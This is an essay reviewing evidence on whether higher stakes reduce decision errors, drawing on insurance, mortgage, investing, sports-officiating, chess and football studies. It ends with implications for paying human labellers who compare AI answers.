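Some health insurance choices have a right answer that doesn't depend on what happens later. For example, two plans might cover the same treatment by the same doctors. One has a deductible of $1,000, so the patient pays the first $1,000 of each year's bills. The other has a deductible of $500 but costs $700 more in premiums. Someone who chooses the lower deductible loses $700 if they stay healthy and still loses $200 if they become seriously ill, so neither bad luck nor a dislike of risk can justify the choice.

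In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) studied 23,894 employees of an American firm that offered many health insurance plans. Most of them chose a plan that was financially worse than another one whatever their health, and they overspent by the equivalent of 24% of their premiums. Low-paid employees made this mistake more often, although the money presumably mattered more to them. Most employees didn't switch to a better plan the following year.

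Many other firms offered similar choices. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor used a national survey of employers that offered both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. They estimate that at roughly half of these firms, the high-deductible plan was the better deal in every case.

Mortgages put much more money at stake. When interest rates fall, American homeowners can usually refinance, or replace their loan with a cheaper one. In an example from NBER's *Borrowers Forgo Billions through Failure to Refinance Mortgages*, a household with a 30-year, $200,000 loan saves over $80,000 in interest, after typical costs, by refinancing when rates drop from 6.5% to 4.5%. In *Failure to Refinance*, Keys, Pope and Pope (2014) estimated that in December 2010, about 20% of the households that would benefit from refinancing and appeared able to do it had not done so.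 The median household that had not refinanced was losing about $11,500 in present value, which counts future savings at a discount.

The 20% figure depends on judgements about who could have refinanced. According to Mortgage News Daily's *The High Cost of Failing to Refinance*, an earlier stage of the calculation gave 41.2%. Removing borrowers who had poor credit scores or small deposits when they took out the loan reduced this to 31.1%. It fell to 20% when the researchers also removed those whose credit or home value they estimated had deteriorated since then. Obstacles that don't appear in such data, like a recent job loss or a plan to move, could reduce it further, but they would have to be very common to bring it close to zero.

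Even with the exponent of 0.5 from the credit cards, the logit model would predict fewer than one error per million households at stakes of $11,500. The comparison is loose, because the people were different and the mortgage savings accrue over many years. More fundamentally, the bank made its customers pick a card, while a mortgage continues until the household acts. The logit model describes how people choose between options they are considering, and some of these homeowners may never have considered refinancing. Those with less wealth and less education were more likely to miss out on the savings, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

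### Drug plans, where the important choices are harder

Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, can buy prescription drug cover from private insurers under Part D. Brown and Jeon (2024), in *Endogenous Information and Simplifying Insurance Choice*, measured how the quality of these choices varied with the stakes. They analysed about 207,000 choices by people who had just enrolled or whose old plan was no longer available, so nobody could keep an existing plan. On average, people had about 26 plans to choose from and picked one that would cost $601 a year more than the cheapest, counting the premium and their expected payments for drugs.

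Brown and Jeon defined the stakes as the standard deviation of a person's expected drug payments across the available plans, which measures how much those payments depended on the choice of plan. Fewer than about 10% of people chose the cheapest plan. People became less likely to choose it as the stakes rose to about $550, and then more likely as the stakes rose further.

The likely reason is that the important choices were also harder. For someone who takes few drugs, the plan with the lowest premium is often the cheapest overall, and premiums are easy to look up. Someone who takes several expensive drugs has more to gain from a good choice, but has to work out how each plan's deductible, charges and gaps in cover apply to every drug. Brown and Jeon reproduce the U-shape with a version of rational inattention in which people see premiums effortlessly but must work to learn the rest. In their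 model, people investigate more as the stakes rise, but at first not enough to make up for the extra difficulty.

People with high stakes also tend to be in worse health, so Brown and Jeon compared the same people's choices in different years. The U-shape remained but was much shallower. In both analyses, people were least likely to choose the cheapest plan when their stakes were in the second-highest fifth. The gap from the lowest fifth was 6.2 percentage points when comparing different people, but only 2.3 points when comparing the same people over time. People did no better in the highest fifth than in the lowest in either analysis.

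Counting only the cheapest plan as the right choice is crude, because plans also differ in quality and in how well they protect against unexpected drug costs. Brown and Jeon estimate that with full information, people would pay $72 more in premiums and $112 less for drugs, saving $40 a year overall. In their model, most of the $601 gap therefore has causes other than a lack of information. But the model treats part of what it can't explain about people's choices as personal taste, and the estimated size of the errors depends on that assumption.

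A similar problem affects how people appear to value different costs. When stakes were low, premiums had a large effect on choices but expected drug payments had almost none. It is much more likely that people didn't know what they would spend at the pharmacy than that they would rather spend a dollar there than on premiums.

Researchers also disagree about whether people learn from expensive mistakes in this market. In *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D*, Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues (2011) compared 2006, the scheme's first year, with 2007. Overspending fell by $298 on average and 81% of people improved, with the largest gains among those who had overspent the most. Part of that last result may be chance, because people whose overspending was unusually high partly through bad luck would probably have done better the next year anyway. But this doesn't explain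 the fall in the whole group's average.

Other studies are less encouraging. Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in *Evolving Choice Inconsistencies in Choice of Prescription Drug Insurance*, found that people lost more over time by not choosing the cheapest plan, and estimated that they learned little. Heiss, McFadden and colleagues, in *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, reported that only about 10% of people switched plans each year and that choices got worse on average after enrolment.

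These findings don't necessarily conflict. A plan that was a good deal one year can become a bad one when its insurer raises the premium, and Abaluck and Gruber attribute most of the growing losses to changes in the plans. Overspending is therefore a poor measure of learning, since it can rise or fall while everyone keeps the same plan.

People may also differ too much for one answer to fit everyone. In *Evaluating Consumers’ Choices of Medicare Part D Plans*, Keane, Ketcham and colleagues (2018) describe the market as a mixture of three behavioural types. Consumers of the type they call "rational" form sensible expectations about drug payments and try to minimise the total cost. A mixture like this could also plausibly explain the credit card data.

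### Investors who suddenly have more to invest

Ideally, a researcher would give some people much more money at random and see whether they handled it more carefully. *Stakes and mistakes* (Andersen, Mukherjee and Nielsen, 2022) comes fairly close to this, using Danish government records on tens of thousands of investors who inherited money after a parent's sudden death. The average inheritance was about €64,500, and the largest quarter averaged €211,500. Most heirs probably had a rough idea of what they would eventually inherit, so the main change was having to manage the money.

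The researchers counted several habits as mistakes. Some investors held only Danish shares, although Denmark makes up less than 1% of the world's stock market. Others owned no mutual funds or concentrated their money in a few companies. Some paid high fees for an index fund, which tracks a stock market index, when a cheaper equivalent was available. Many showed the disposition effect, a tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it.

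Rich investors are far less likely than poor ones to hold only Danish shares, but most of this difference must have causes other than the stakes, such as education or the fact that people who invest well become richer. In the poorest twentieth of investors by financial wealth, 88% held only Danish shares, compared with 16% in the richest twentieth. But inheriting a million kroner (about €134,000) reduced the share of people with only Danish shares by just 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 55%, even after five years.

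A constant effect per million kroner may not describe small investors well, because an extra €10,000 could matter a lot to someone who had €1,000. But the average change after inheriting, across large and small inheritances, was also modest, at 3.3 percentage points. Andersen and colleagues found that much of the improvement came from investments the parent had already held, so the heirs' own decisions improved even less.

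People who inherit more may differ in other ways from those who inherit less, for example by coming from richer families. To address this, Andersen and colleagues compared heirs who had equally wealthy parents and had grown up with the same number of siblings. Some had lost an adult sibling before the parent died and so received a larger share. The larger inheritances again improved diversification, but only slightly.

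Holding only Danish shares may not be a mistake, because some people may simply like investing in companies they know. Paying more than necessary for an index fund is much more clearly a mistake, because the investor gets nothing for the extra fee. A fee that is 0.3 percentage points too high costs an investor with a million kroner 3,000 kroner a year. Yet inheriting a million kroner had no statistically significant effect on these fees, with an estimated reduction of only 0.005 percentage points. The estimated reduction was 0.026 percentage points larger among people with training in economics or finance. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's view that incentives work better when people already have the relevant knowledge, although the effect was still very small.

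More recent evidence suggests that higher stakes can even make investors' decisions worse. *Stakes and investor behaviors* (Sui and Wang, 2025) studied people who traded both with their own money and in a simulated account, and found that they showed stronger biases and earned lower returns with real money. *Higher stakes lead to worse stock performance, research finds* (Alsup, 2022) reports that in their real accounts they traded more often, held fewer different shares, and were more likely to buy shares that had recently gone up and risky shares with a small chance of a large gain.

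Some of this may be taste, since people who enjoy gambling probably enjoy it more with real money. Selling at a loss is also more painful when the loss is real, which gives investors a reason to avoid it even though avoiding it costs them money. And the investors decided how to use each account, so some may have used the simulation to try cautious strategies that they never intended to follow with their savings.

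## Recorded decisions of professionals and contestants

Most households choose a mortgage or a credit card only a few times, so they get little practice. Professionals may make the same kind of decision thousands of times, with their reputations at risk. In sport, researchers can often use cameras and computers to establish the right answer afterwards and check whether experts make fewer mistakes when a decision matters more.

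### Umpires and the attention budget

When a baseball batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate judges whether it passed through the strike zone, an invisible area in front of the batter. The pitch is a strike if it did and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base.

Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*, compared about 3.2 million of these calls with camera records of where the ball went. Umpires were right 84% of the time. The researchers measured the stakes of each call by how much it would change the home team's chance of winning, estimated from five million simulated games. The average call changed it by 1.4 percentage points, and only one call in a hundred changed it by more than about 8 points. NBER's *Among Umpires, Calls Improve When the Stakes Are High*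 (2021) gives an example of such a call, in which a team trails by three runs in the last inning with the bases loaded, nobody out and two strikes against the batter.

Within the same game, raising the stakes by one standard deviation (1.6 points of winning chance) raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy on the current call fell by about 0.3 points for each standard deviation increase in the stakes earlier in the inning, and by about 0.5 points for each standard deviation increase in the stakes expected later in the inning. These estimates come from the working paper, which gives slightly different figures in different places. The journal version, Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2025), describes the same pattern.

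Umpires' accuracy rises far less with the stakes than a logit model with a fixed β predicts. Under that model, umpires who are right 84% of the time with 1.4 points at stake would miss about one call in 13,000 with 8 points at stake. Extending the researchers' straight-line estimate to 8 points gives an accuracy of only 86.5%, or about one miss in seven, and a stakes exponent of about 0.07. This exponent is probably too low, because many pitches are so far from the edge of the zone that nobody misjudges them. If half of all calls were that easy, accuracy on the others would rise from 68% to 73%, for an exponent of about 0.16. Laboratory subjects looking at coloured balls had much the same exponent.

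Archsmith and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that umpires have a limited supply of attention to draw on during an inning. An umpire who has just concentrated hard has less attention left, and one who expects a crucial call soon saves some for it. The short break after each team's turn at bat seems to restore this supply, since the stakes in earlier innings had no detectable effect on accuracy.

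By the same estimates, a call with one standard deviation more at stake gains 0.6 points of accuracy, and each other call in the same turn at bat loses about 0.05 points if the umpire anticipates the important one. There are usually five or six other calls, so together they lose about 0.3 points, half of what the important call gains. If every call became more important at once, as in a championship game, accuracy would therefore rise by less than the comparison between calls suggests.

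The effect of current stakes was weakest in the ninth inning, usually the last, where it was less than a third of its size in the third and fourth innings. Archsmith and colleagues suggest that umpires get tired. But stakes are also higher and more varied in the ninth, and if the exponent is low, each further increase in stakes should matter less.

Umpires may also face easier or harder pitches at important moments. Controlling for the speed, spin and type of pitch hardly changed the estimates, but the listed controls don't include how close the ball came to the edge of the strike zone, which affects difficulty most. If pitchers aim differently at important moments, accuracy could change without umpires concentrating any harder.

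It is also unclear how well winning chances measure what an umpire has at stake. Umpires gain nothing when a particular team wins. In Maryland Today's *MLB Umpires Save Energy for the Hard Calls*, Archsmith suggests that they want to avoid the public attention that follows a mistake at a big moment. That attention probably tracks winning chances fairly well in a close game, but a famous player or a large television audience could also affect it.

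A contest for professional inflation forecasters provides evidence over days instead of seconds. The forecasters could update their forecasts at any time, and the contest rewarded accuracy on particular dates. *Incentive-driven inattention* finds that their effort responded both to the contest and to official data releases, which made updating easier. According to its model, forecasts would be most accurate if the contest date coincided with a data release. These results support the idea that experts weigh effort against reward. Accuracy alone would be a poor test of that idea because forecasts normally improve as more data come in, so an accurate forecast on the contest date could reflect better information rather than harder work.

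### When one kind of mistake becomes more costly

Raising the stakes can change which mistakes people make without changing how many they make. Suppose a tennis official thinks there is a 55% chance that a ball landed out. If both mistakes are equally bad, the official should call it out. But if a wrong "out" is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong "in", the official should call it in, because calling it out has an expected loss of 0.45 × 1.5 ≈ 0.68, compared with 0.55 for calling it in.

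In 2006, tennis tournaments began to let players challenge officials' calls. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed the whole stadium where the ball had landed. If an official had missed an out ball during a rally, the correction decided the point. Correcting a wrong "out" call was more awkward because the call had already stopped play, so the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

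*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis officials' original calls in 109 matches without a challenge system and 589 matches with one. Hawk-Eye recorded the ball in both groups, so even unchallenged calls could be checked. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the challenge system raised the rate of wrong "in" calls by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

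Overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Within 100 mm of the line, the error rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. On serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, it rose by 7.3 percentage points, from about 32%. The prospect of public correction made officials more reluctant to call balls out, but not noticeably better at seeing where close serves landed.

Officials also adjusted during matches, calling more of the close balls "in" after Hawk-Eye overturned an "out" call and fewer after it overturned an "in" call. The adjustment was larger after a wrong "out" call, as one would expect if officials found that mistake more embarrassing.

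Tournaments did not adopt challenges at random, so other differences between them could explain some of the shift. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments that appeared both with and without challenges, their combined measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. The shift also seemed weaker in late rounds, where more is at stake for the players, than in early ones. But organisers give late-round matches to better officials, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the officials' skill.

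A machine learning from these calls could not capture the change by assuming more or less noise. A logit model that rewarded only correct calls would treat wrong "in" and wrong "out" calls the same. To explain why one became more common and the other less common, the machine would need to represent that one mistake is worse for the official than the other. Officials who call a doubtful ball in to avoid an argument may be choosing well by their own goals, even when Hawk-Eye shows that the call was wrong.

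Baseball umpires have a similar bias, and it may grow when a call matters more. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike?*, analysed over a million pitches and found that umpires call a smaller strike zone when the batter already has two strikes and a larger one when he has three balls. In the corners of the zone, the chance of a strike call fell by as much as 19 percentage points with two strikes. Umpires may be avoiding calls that would immediately put a batter out or send him to first base.

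Baseball Prospectus, a baseball analysis publication, disputes this interpretation. The strike zone also shrinks after a single strike, even though a second strike would not end the batter's turn, and the third ball changes the zone no more than the first or second. Umpires might instead rely on what they expect to see. A pitcher who is ahead risks less by aiming outside the zone, so a doubtful pitch is more likely to be a ball. Under either explanation, the count of balls and strikes affects both the stakes and the umpire's bias, so the link between stakes and accuracy is harder to interpret.

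Major League Baseball introduced its own challenge system in 2026. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* that umpires moved the edge of the zone they called towards that of the automated zone. But they distinguished balls from strikes no more sharply than the trend before 2026 would predict, and they still called a larger zone with three balls and a smaller one with two strikes. The league changed the official definition of the zone at the same time, so fear of correction may not explain all of the movement.

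### Saving a challenge for an important call

Baseball's challenge system also gives players a decision with a best move that a researcher can estimate. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only if the umpire was right. Let q be the chance that the umpire was wrong, G the runs a team would expect to gain from a correction, and L the runs it would expect to lose later by having one challenge fewer. A challenge is worthwhile if

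q × G > (1 − q) × L.

*Challenge or Pass?* (Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues, 2026) describes two first-inning calls with very different stakes. Starling Marte took a called third strike that ended the inning with two runners on base. A correction would have been worth 0.78 runs, so a challenge was worthwhile if he thought it had more than about a 10% chance of success. He let the call stand, although tracking data put the pitch outside the zone. Nathaniel Lowe successfully challenged the first pitch of his turn at bat with nobody on base. That correction was worth only 0.03 runs, so he should have been about 73% sure before challenging.

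Over 983 games, players' challenges recovered an average of 0.452 runs per game for the two teams together. The researchers' best policy would have recovered 0.536, or 18.5% more, by challenging more often and accepting more failures. A player with perfect eyesight could have recovered 1.347, so players lost far fewer runs by choosing badly when to challenge than by failing to see the pitch accurately.

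These mistakes don't seem to be confined to unimportant calls. Under the best policy, teams would win about 2.7 challenges per game instead of 2.5, and each win would be worth 0.199 runs on average instead of 0.180. By these figures, about three-fifths of the improvement comes from correcting calls that are worth more, and the rest from correcting a larger number of calls. If players already chose very well when a lot was at stake, they would gain less from redirecting their challenges.

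The calculation depends on a model of what players could see, because nobody recorded how confident they were. It also counts runs rather than wins. A run matters little when one team is far ahead, so players may have good reason to let stand some calls they would challenge under the policy. Players were new to the system and may improve. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Ran Abramitzky and coworkers that found that tennis players' use of challenges was close to optimal.

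### Chess

Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with up to six pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides, so moves in these positions can be judged exactly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used this to identify blunders, which they defined as moves that turn a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They examined 24.6 million positions from online amateur games and 880,000 from games between top players.

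They measured difficulty by the share of available moves that were blunders. In their simplest model, players are c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. If s is the share of blunders, then

blunder rate = s / (c − (c − 1) × s).

This is a logit model in which every blunder is equally bad. The best-fitting value of c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The table shows what these values imply.

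| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs' predicted blunder rate | Top players' predicted blunder rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 90% | 38% | 8% |

The difficulty of a chess position predicted blunders better than skill or time did. Top players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of moves were bad than weak amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were bad. The share of bad moves doesn't fully capture difficulty, because in a few common positions stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

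The study doesn't measure stakes directly. Tournament games matter more than casual online games, but tournament players are also much better and usually have more time, so their lower error rate is weak evidence about the effect of stakes. Anderson and colleagues also count turning a win into a draw as the same kind of mistake as turning it into a loss, although the loss gives up twice as many points.

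Time is also a misleading measure of effort. In games where each player had three minutes for all their moves, blunders rose sharply when only a few seconds were left, but extra time beyond about ten seconds made little difference. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in identical positions. They were probably thinking longer because they didn't know what to do.

In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) graded more than 80,000 moves by professional chess players using Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. Faster moves were better on average, even after accounting for the complexity of the position and the time left. For a given thinking time, players did worse when they were short of time or the position was more complex.

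One of the study's measures of difficulty was the gap between the best move and the second-best. Players took longer when the gap was small, so the decisions with the least at stake in this sense got the most thought. An observer who used thinking time to judge how much players cared about a move would wrongly conclude that they cared most about these decisions.

*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) offers a hint that chess players depart from the best move more often when doing so hurts them less. A player who is well ahead can often play a slightly worse move and still win. Other things being equal, players who were ahead by more than half a pawn departed from the computer's choice about 7 percentage points more often than players in balanced positions. For players who were behind by that much, the difference was only about 1 point.

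But some of those departures may not be mistakes. As Anderson and colleagues point out, a chess program may score one move higher than another even when both lead to the same result. A player in a winning position might reasonably choose a simpler move over the highest-scoring one.

### Fourth downs

American football coaches have the opposite reputation, for making the same serious mistake year after year. A team gets four attempts to advance the ball ten yards. If it is still short after three, the coach can have the team kick or "go for it", which means using the last attempt to try to gain the remaining yards. A kick can score three points or move the ball far down the field before the other team takes over. If the team goes for it and succeeds, it keeps the ball, but if it fails, the other team takes over where the play ended.

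The economist David Romer compared these options in 2006 by the points a team could expect from each. As *Simulation-Based Decision Making in the NFL using NFLSimulatoR* (2021) explains, the value of going for it is

chance of success × value of a first down + chance of failure × value of the other team's possession.

Suppose a team that goes for it on fourth down has a 60% chance of making a first down. A first down is worth 3 points, and giving the other team the ball there is worth −1. Going for it is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 points, so the coach should do it if kicking is worth less.

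Romer used only decisions from the first quarter of games, when coaches don't worry much about the clock. He concluded that coaches kicked more often than they should have if their goal was to win. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) reports that nearly all later researchers agreed coaches were too cautious, including Yam and Lopez, who measured the stakes by the chance of winning instead of points.

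The size of the coaches' mistake is less certain. Football records round the distance a team still needs, so "one yard" can mean a few inches or well over a yard. Coaches can see the difference and may go for it mainly when the true distance is short. If so, an analyst who applies their success rate to the other one-yard plays will overestimate how often going for it would have worked. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics* cites work by Lopez showing that rounding may have led earlier studies to overstate coaches' caution, although Lopez still found them too cautious.

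For many individual plays, the right choice is uncertain. *Analytics, have some humility* (2023) examines a play on which going for it appeared to raise the chance of winning by 1.1 percentage points compared with a field goal, a kick worth three points. When the researchers refitted their model to resampled data, 44% of the new models gave a higher chance of winning for the field goal. On other plays, nearly all the models produced the same recommendation.

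This uncertainty can make errors appear to become rarer as stakes rise when they don't. If an analyst often misidentifies the better option on close plays, a perfect coach will seem to make many mistakes when little is at stake and almost none when a lot is. The same problem affects any study that estimates the right answer, including those that grade chess moves with a program. A researcher can reduce it by excluding decisions where the answer is doubtful, but that also removes most of the low-stakes decisions needed for comparison.

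Coaches may also want something besides winning. Fans and owners may blame a coach more for a failed gamble than for a routine kick, so a coach who kicks to keep his job may be serving his own goals well. *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) looks for the attitude to risk that best explains coaches' choices from 2014 to 2022, and finds that they accepted more risk in the opponent's half of the field than in their own. This approach treats the kind of kick that Romer counted as a mistake as evidence of caution.

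Coaches' average tolerance for risk on fourth down rose over those nine seasons, bringing their decisions closer to the advice they had long ignored. A game was presumably about as important to a coach in 2022 as in 2014, so higher stakes probably don't explain the change. Coaches may have learned from the published analyses, which would mean they had corrected an error. Or the analyses may have made a failed attempt easier to defend, so that coaches had less to lose by trying.

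## Choices whose consequences are imagined or fall on others

Unlike the coaches, umpires and investors, a labeller who compares two AI answers usually has very little of their own to lose. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people earned €14 an hour for comparing about 90 pairs of computer programs an hour, or roughly 16 cents a pair, whichever program they picked. The 428 people who compared AI-generated interfaces for *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) earned $16 an hour. Flat rates like these are usual, and they are the same whether the answers concern a recipe or the dose of a heart drug.

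Borne stakes are what the chooser personally gains or loses. Described stakes are the consequences given in the text, either for someone else or for the chooser in an imagined situation. Almost all the evidence so far concerns borne stakes, but a question about a drug differs from one about a recipe mainly in its described stakes.

Labellers may still care about the user, take pride in their work or fear losing their jobs. Suppose a wrong label on any topic costs a labeller the equivalent of 5 cents in pride and lost work, plus a thousandth of a cent for every dollar of harm to a stranger. A $1 mistake about a recipe then costs the labeller about 5 cents, and a $10,000 mistake about a drug costs 15 cents. With a stakes exponent of 0.15, as in several of the laboratory experiments, an error rate of 20% on the recipe becomes 16% on the drug. Because the described stakes rise ten-thousandfold,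 the exponent measured against them is only about 0.02. These weights are invented, and the true ones could be much larger, but they show how described stakes could have little effect on error rates.

### Imagined money

Economists have long argued about whether they need to pay their subjects. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, counts 36 studies in Camerer and Hogarth's review that compared unpaid with paid choices. In 26 of them, the typical answer differed between paid and unpaid choices on at least one measure.

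Some of the differences are clearly biases. People say they would pay more for things than they actually pay. Gneezy's *Experimental methods* (2026) cites a review of 28 studies in which the median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35. In an experiment that Fitzgerald reanalysed, shoppers could pick one of two strawberry yogurts or neither. They were 18 percentage points more likely to pick a yogurt when they didn't have to buy it.

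The effect on noise is less consistent. Real money often reduces scatter, but the shoppers' answers were less scattered when the purchase was imaginary. This is partly because answers to a yes-or-no question vary most when half the people say yes, so once more than half do, a further shift towards "yes" makes the answers more uniform. People can therefore agree more because more of them are making the same mistake, which is a good reason not to treat agreement between labellers as accuracy.

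The evidence is also mixed on whether people respond to the size of an imaginary payoff. In Holt and Laury's lottery experiment, subjects became much more cautious when the real prizes grew, but multiplying hypothetical prizes by as much as 90 hardly changed their choices. In the Allais experiment in Nairobi, however, Gneezy and colleagues found that choices over large imaginary prizes predicted choices over large real prizes better than choices over small real prizes did. Neither experiment measured errors, so neither shows whether imagined stakes make people more careful.

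### What a null average difference shows

Several recent studies found no significant difference between paid and unpaid answers, on average, in tests of reflection, patience or attitudes to risk. (Enke and colleagues' similar results for no pay and standard pay are among them.) Some researchers have cited such findings as a reason to stop paying subjects. Fitzgerald objects that an average difference of zero doesn't show that pay is irrelevant to an experiment that changes something else as well. With a treatment that is either on or off, the outcome can be written as

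outcome = a + b₁ × treatment + b₂ × unpaid + b₃ × treatment × unpaid.

The average difference between unpaid and paid subjects is b₂ plus b₃ times the share of people who got the treatment. But only b₃ matters for the treatment's effect, and a study that varies only pay can't estimate it.

Suppose unpaid labellers make errors on 20% of recipe questions and 20% of drug questions, while labellers with a bonus make errors on 25% and 15%. With equally many questions of each kind, both groups have an average error rate of 20%. Someone comparing only the averages would conclude that the bonus made no difference, even though only the labellers with a bonus were more careful about drugs than about recipes.

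Real examples are rarer, because few experiments vary both pay and something else. In one, people divided five euros between themselves and a stranger. They gave away about 9 percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The effect of presenting the choice as giving instead of taking also seemed to differ by about 10 points between real and imaginary money, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. Fitzgerald also mentions a vaccination study in which offering a donation made people less willing to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do it. In the Nairobi anchoring task, by contrast, standard pay had no detectable effect on how strongly the anchor influenced people's answers, although the data don't rule out a change of up to about a third.

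Gneezy argues against making payment compulsory, partly because payment schemes can themselves cause errors. In one experiment, researchers told participants the correct probability of an event and then asked them to report it, under a payment rule designed to reward honesty. Explaining the rule in detail pushed the error rate above 40%, and people were most truthful when they knew least about how the payment worked. Gneezy also suggests that money is more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction, although the vaccination study is an exception. Unpaid choices may therefore be good enough when only the direction matters.

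Gneezy and Fitzgerald disagree less than they seem to. Gneezy would keep payment as the normal practice, and Fitzgerald would accept paying for only a random selection of choices. But Fitzgerald's point about b₃ matters more here, because whether flat pay makes labellers ignore described stakes is a question about b₃. Finding that paid and unpaid labellers are equally accurate overall would not answer it.

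### Other people's gains and losses

A labeller's choice also differs from a shopper's because somebody else gets the result. Patricia Lockwood and colleagues reported in 2017 that people were less willing to squeeze a hand grip hard to earn money for a stranger than for themselves, and squeezed less hard even when they had agreed to do it for the stranger. Reading two long answers carefully is a different kind of effort, but if people also make less of this effort for others, labellers will make more errors than users choosing for themselves.

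People can also choose better when the consequences fall on someone else. In experiments that Ola Andersson and colleagues published in 2016, people took more risks with a stranger's money than with their own, but only when losses were possible. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, seemed to affect them less when they chose for the stranger. They chose better for the stranger if loss aversion is an error, but worse if it reflects what people really want.

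Even a labeller who cares deeply about users may not respond much to the size of a harm. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics pointed out that the survey described all three numbers as small shares of the bird population, which may have made them seem alike. Most later surveys find that people offer more when more is at stake, but the increase is often much less than proportional.

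Almost anybody shown the numbers side by side would save 200,000 birds rather than 2,000. The numbers have less effect when different people see them separately, or when one person sees them in separate questions. Labellers are in a similar position. They compare two answers about a drug and then two answers about a recipe, but nobody asks them to compare the drug with the recipe. If a harm 100 times as large feels only 10% worse, even a labeller who gives the user's feelings the same weight as their own will be only slightly more careful about the larger harm.

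### Crowd workers and bonuses

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that paying online workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk more per task led them to do more tasks but not to do them better. The workers were paid regardless of quality, so the result is better evidence about flat pay than about rewards for accuracy.

In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested social and financial incentives on workers who answered questions about a website's content. Most had little effect. The most successful combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. In 2015, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for accurate work improved quality only when the bonus was big enough to notice and the task was one where extra effort produces better answers. The second condition matches the difference between counting dots and judging angles.

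Instructions can matter as much as pay. In an experiment with 307 people who labelled images, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that combining clear rules with pay for accuracy made the labels more accurate, and that the rules improved accuracy more per unit of labour cost than the pay did.

*Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) comes closest to testing the effect of described stakes. Workers marked the centres of cells in images. The researchers told some that the job had a meaningful purpose, told others that their work would be thrown away, and gave a third group no explanation. Americans who were told of the purpose placed 3.9 percentage points more of their marks within two pixels of the true centre than workers who got no explanation, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Indian workers who were told of the purpose showed no such improvement.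 Workers who expected their marks to be discarded did 7.2 points worse. They may have cared less, or they may have realised that nobody would check. The researchers described the importance of the whole job, not of individual images, so the experiment can't show whether workers concentrate on the images that matter most.

### Paying labellers for accuracy

Paying for accuracy doesn't have to cost more than paying a flat fee. In *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations*, Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues (2024) asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. Some got a flat fee. Others could earn a bonus of $10 for a perfect forecast, halved for each percentage point of error. The researchers set the amounts so that both groups could expect to earn about the same. The average forecast was 6.1% with the flat fee and 2.7% with the bonus, which was much closer to what professional forecasters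 expected. The bonus group's forecasts also had almost a third less spread, and that group spent longer on the task.

Unlike an inflation forecast, which can be checked a year later, a comparison of two essays may never have a right answer. *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives* (2016) raises this objection to bonuses for subjective work in general, since somebody has to be able to tell which answers are good. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose showing labellers the same pair again to check whether they give the same answer. They note that error rates above 20% are common in preference data, and that without checks people tend to save effort by labelling at random.

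*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests what such a check might find. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference and was equally likely to slip on every pair, that would mean an error rate of 20%, because both choices would be right or both wrong 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. However, some people may have changed their minds, and ten people is a very small sample. The researchers kept only the pairs in which people had first called one answer "much better", since those choices were more consistent.

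Checking whether labellers agree with themselves can't detect a mistake they make twice. A company can instead hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones and pay a bonus to labellers who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a labeller who chooses how much effort to make, and one version treats that effort as β itself. If the pass mark is fixed, labellers can relax as the number of hidden questions grows, because a longer test is less likely to fail them by bad luck. Keeping effort up requires a stricter pass mark, which makes passing depend partly on luck again. As a result, the variance in who passes shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of hidden questions, whereas it would shrink exponentially if effort were fixed.

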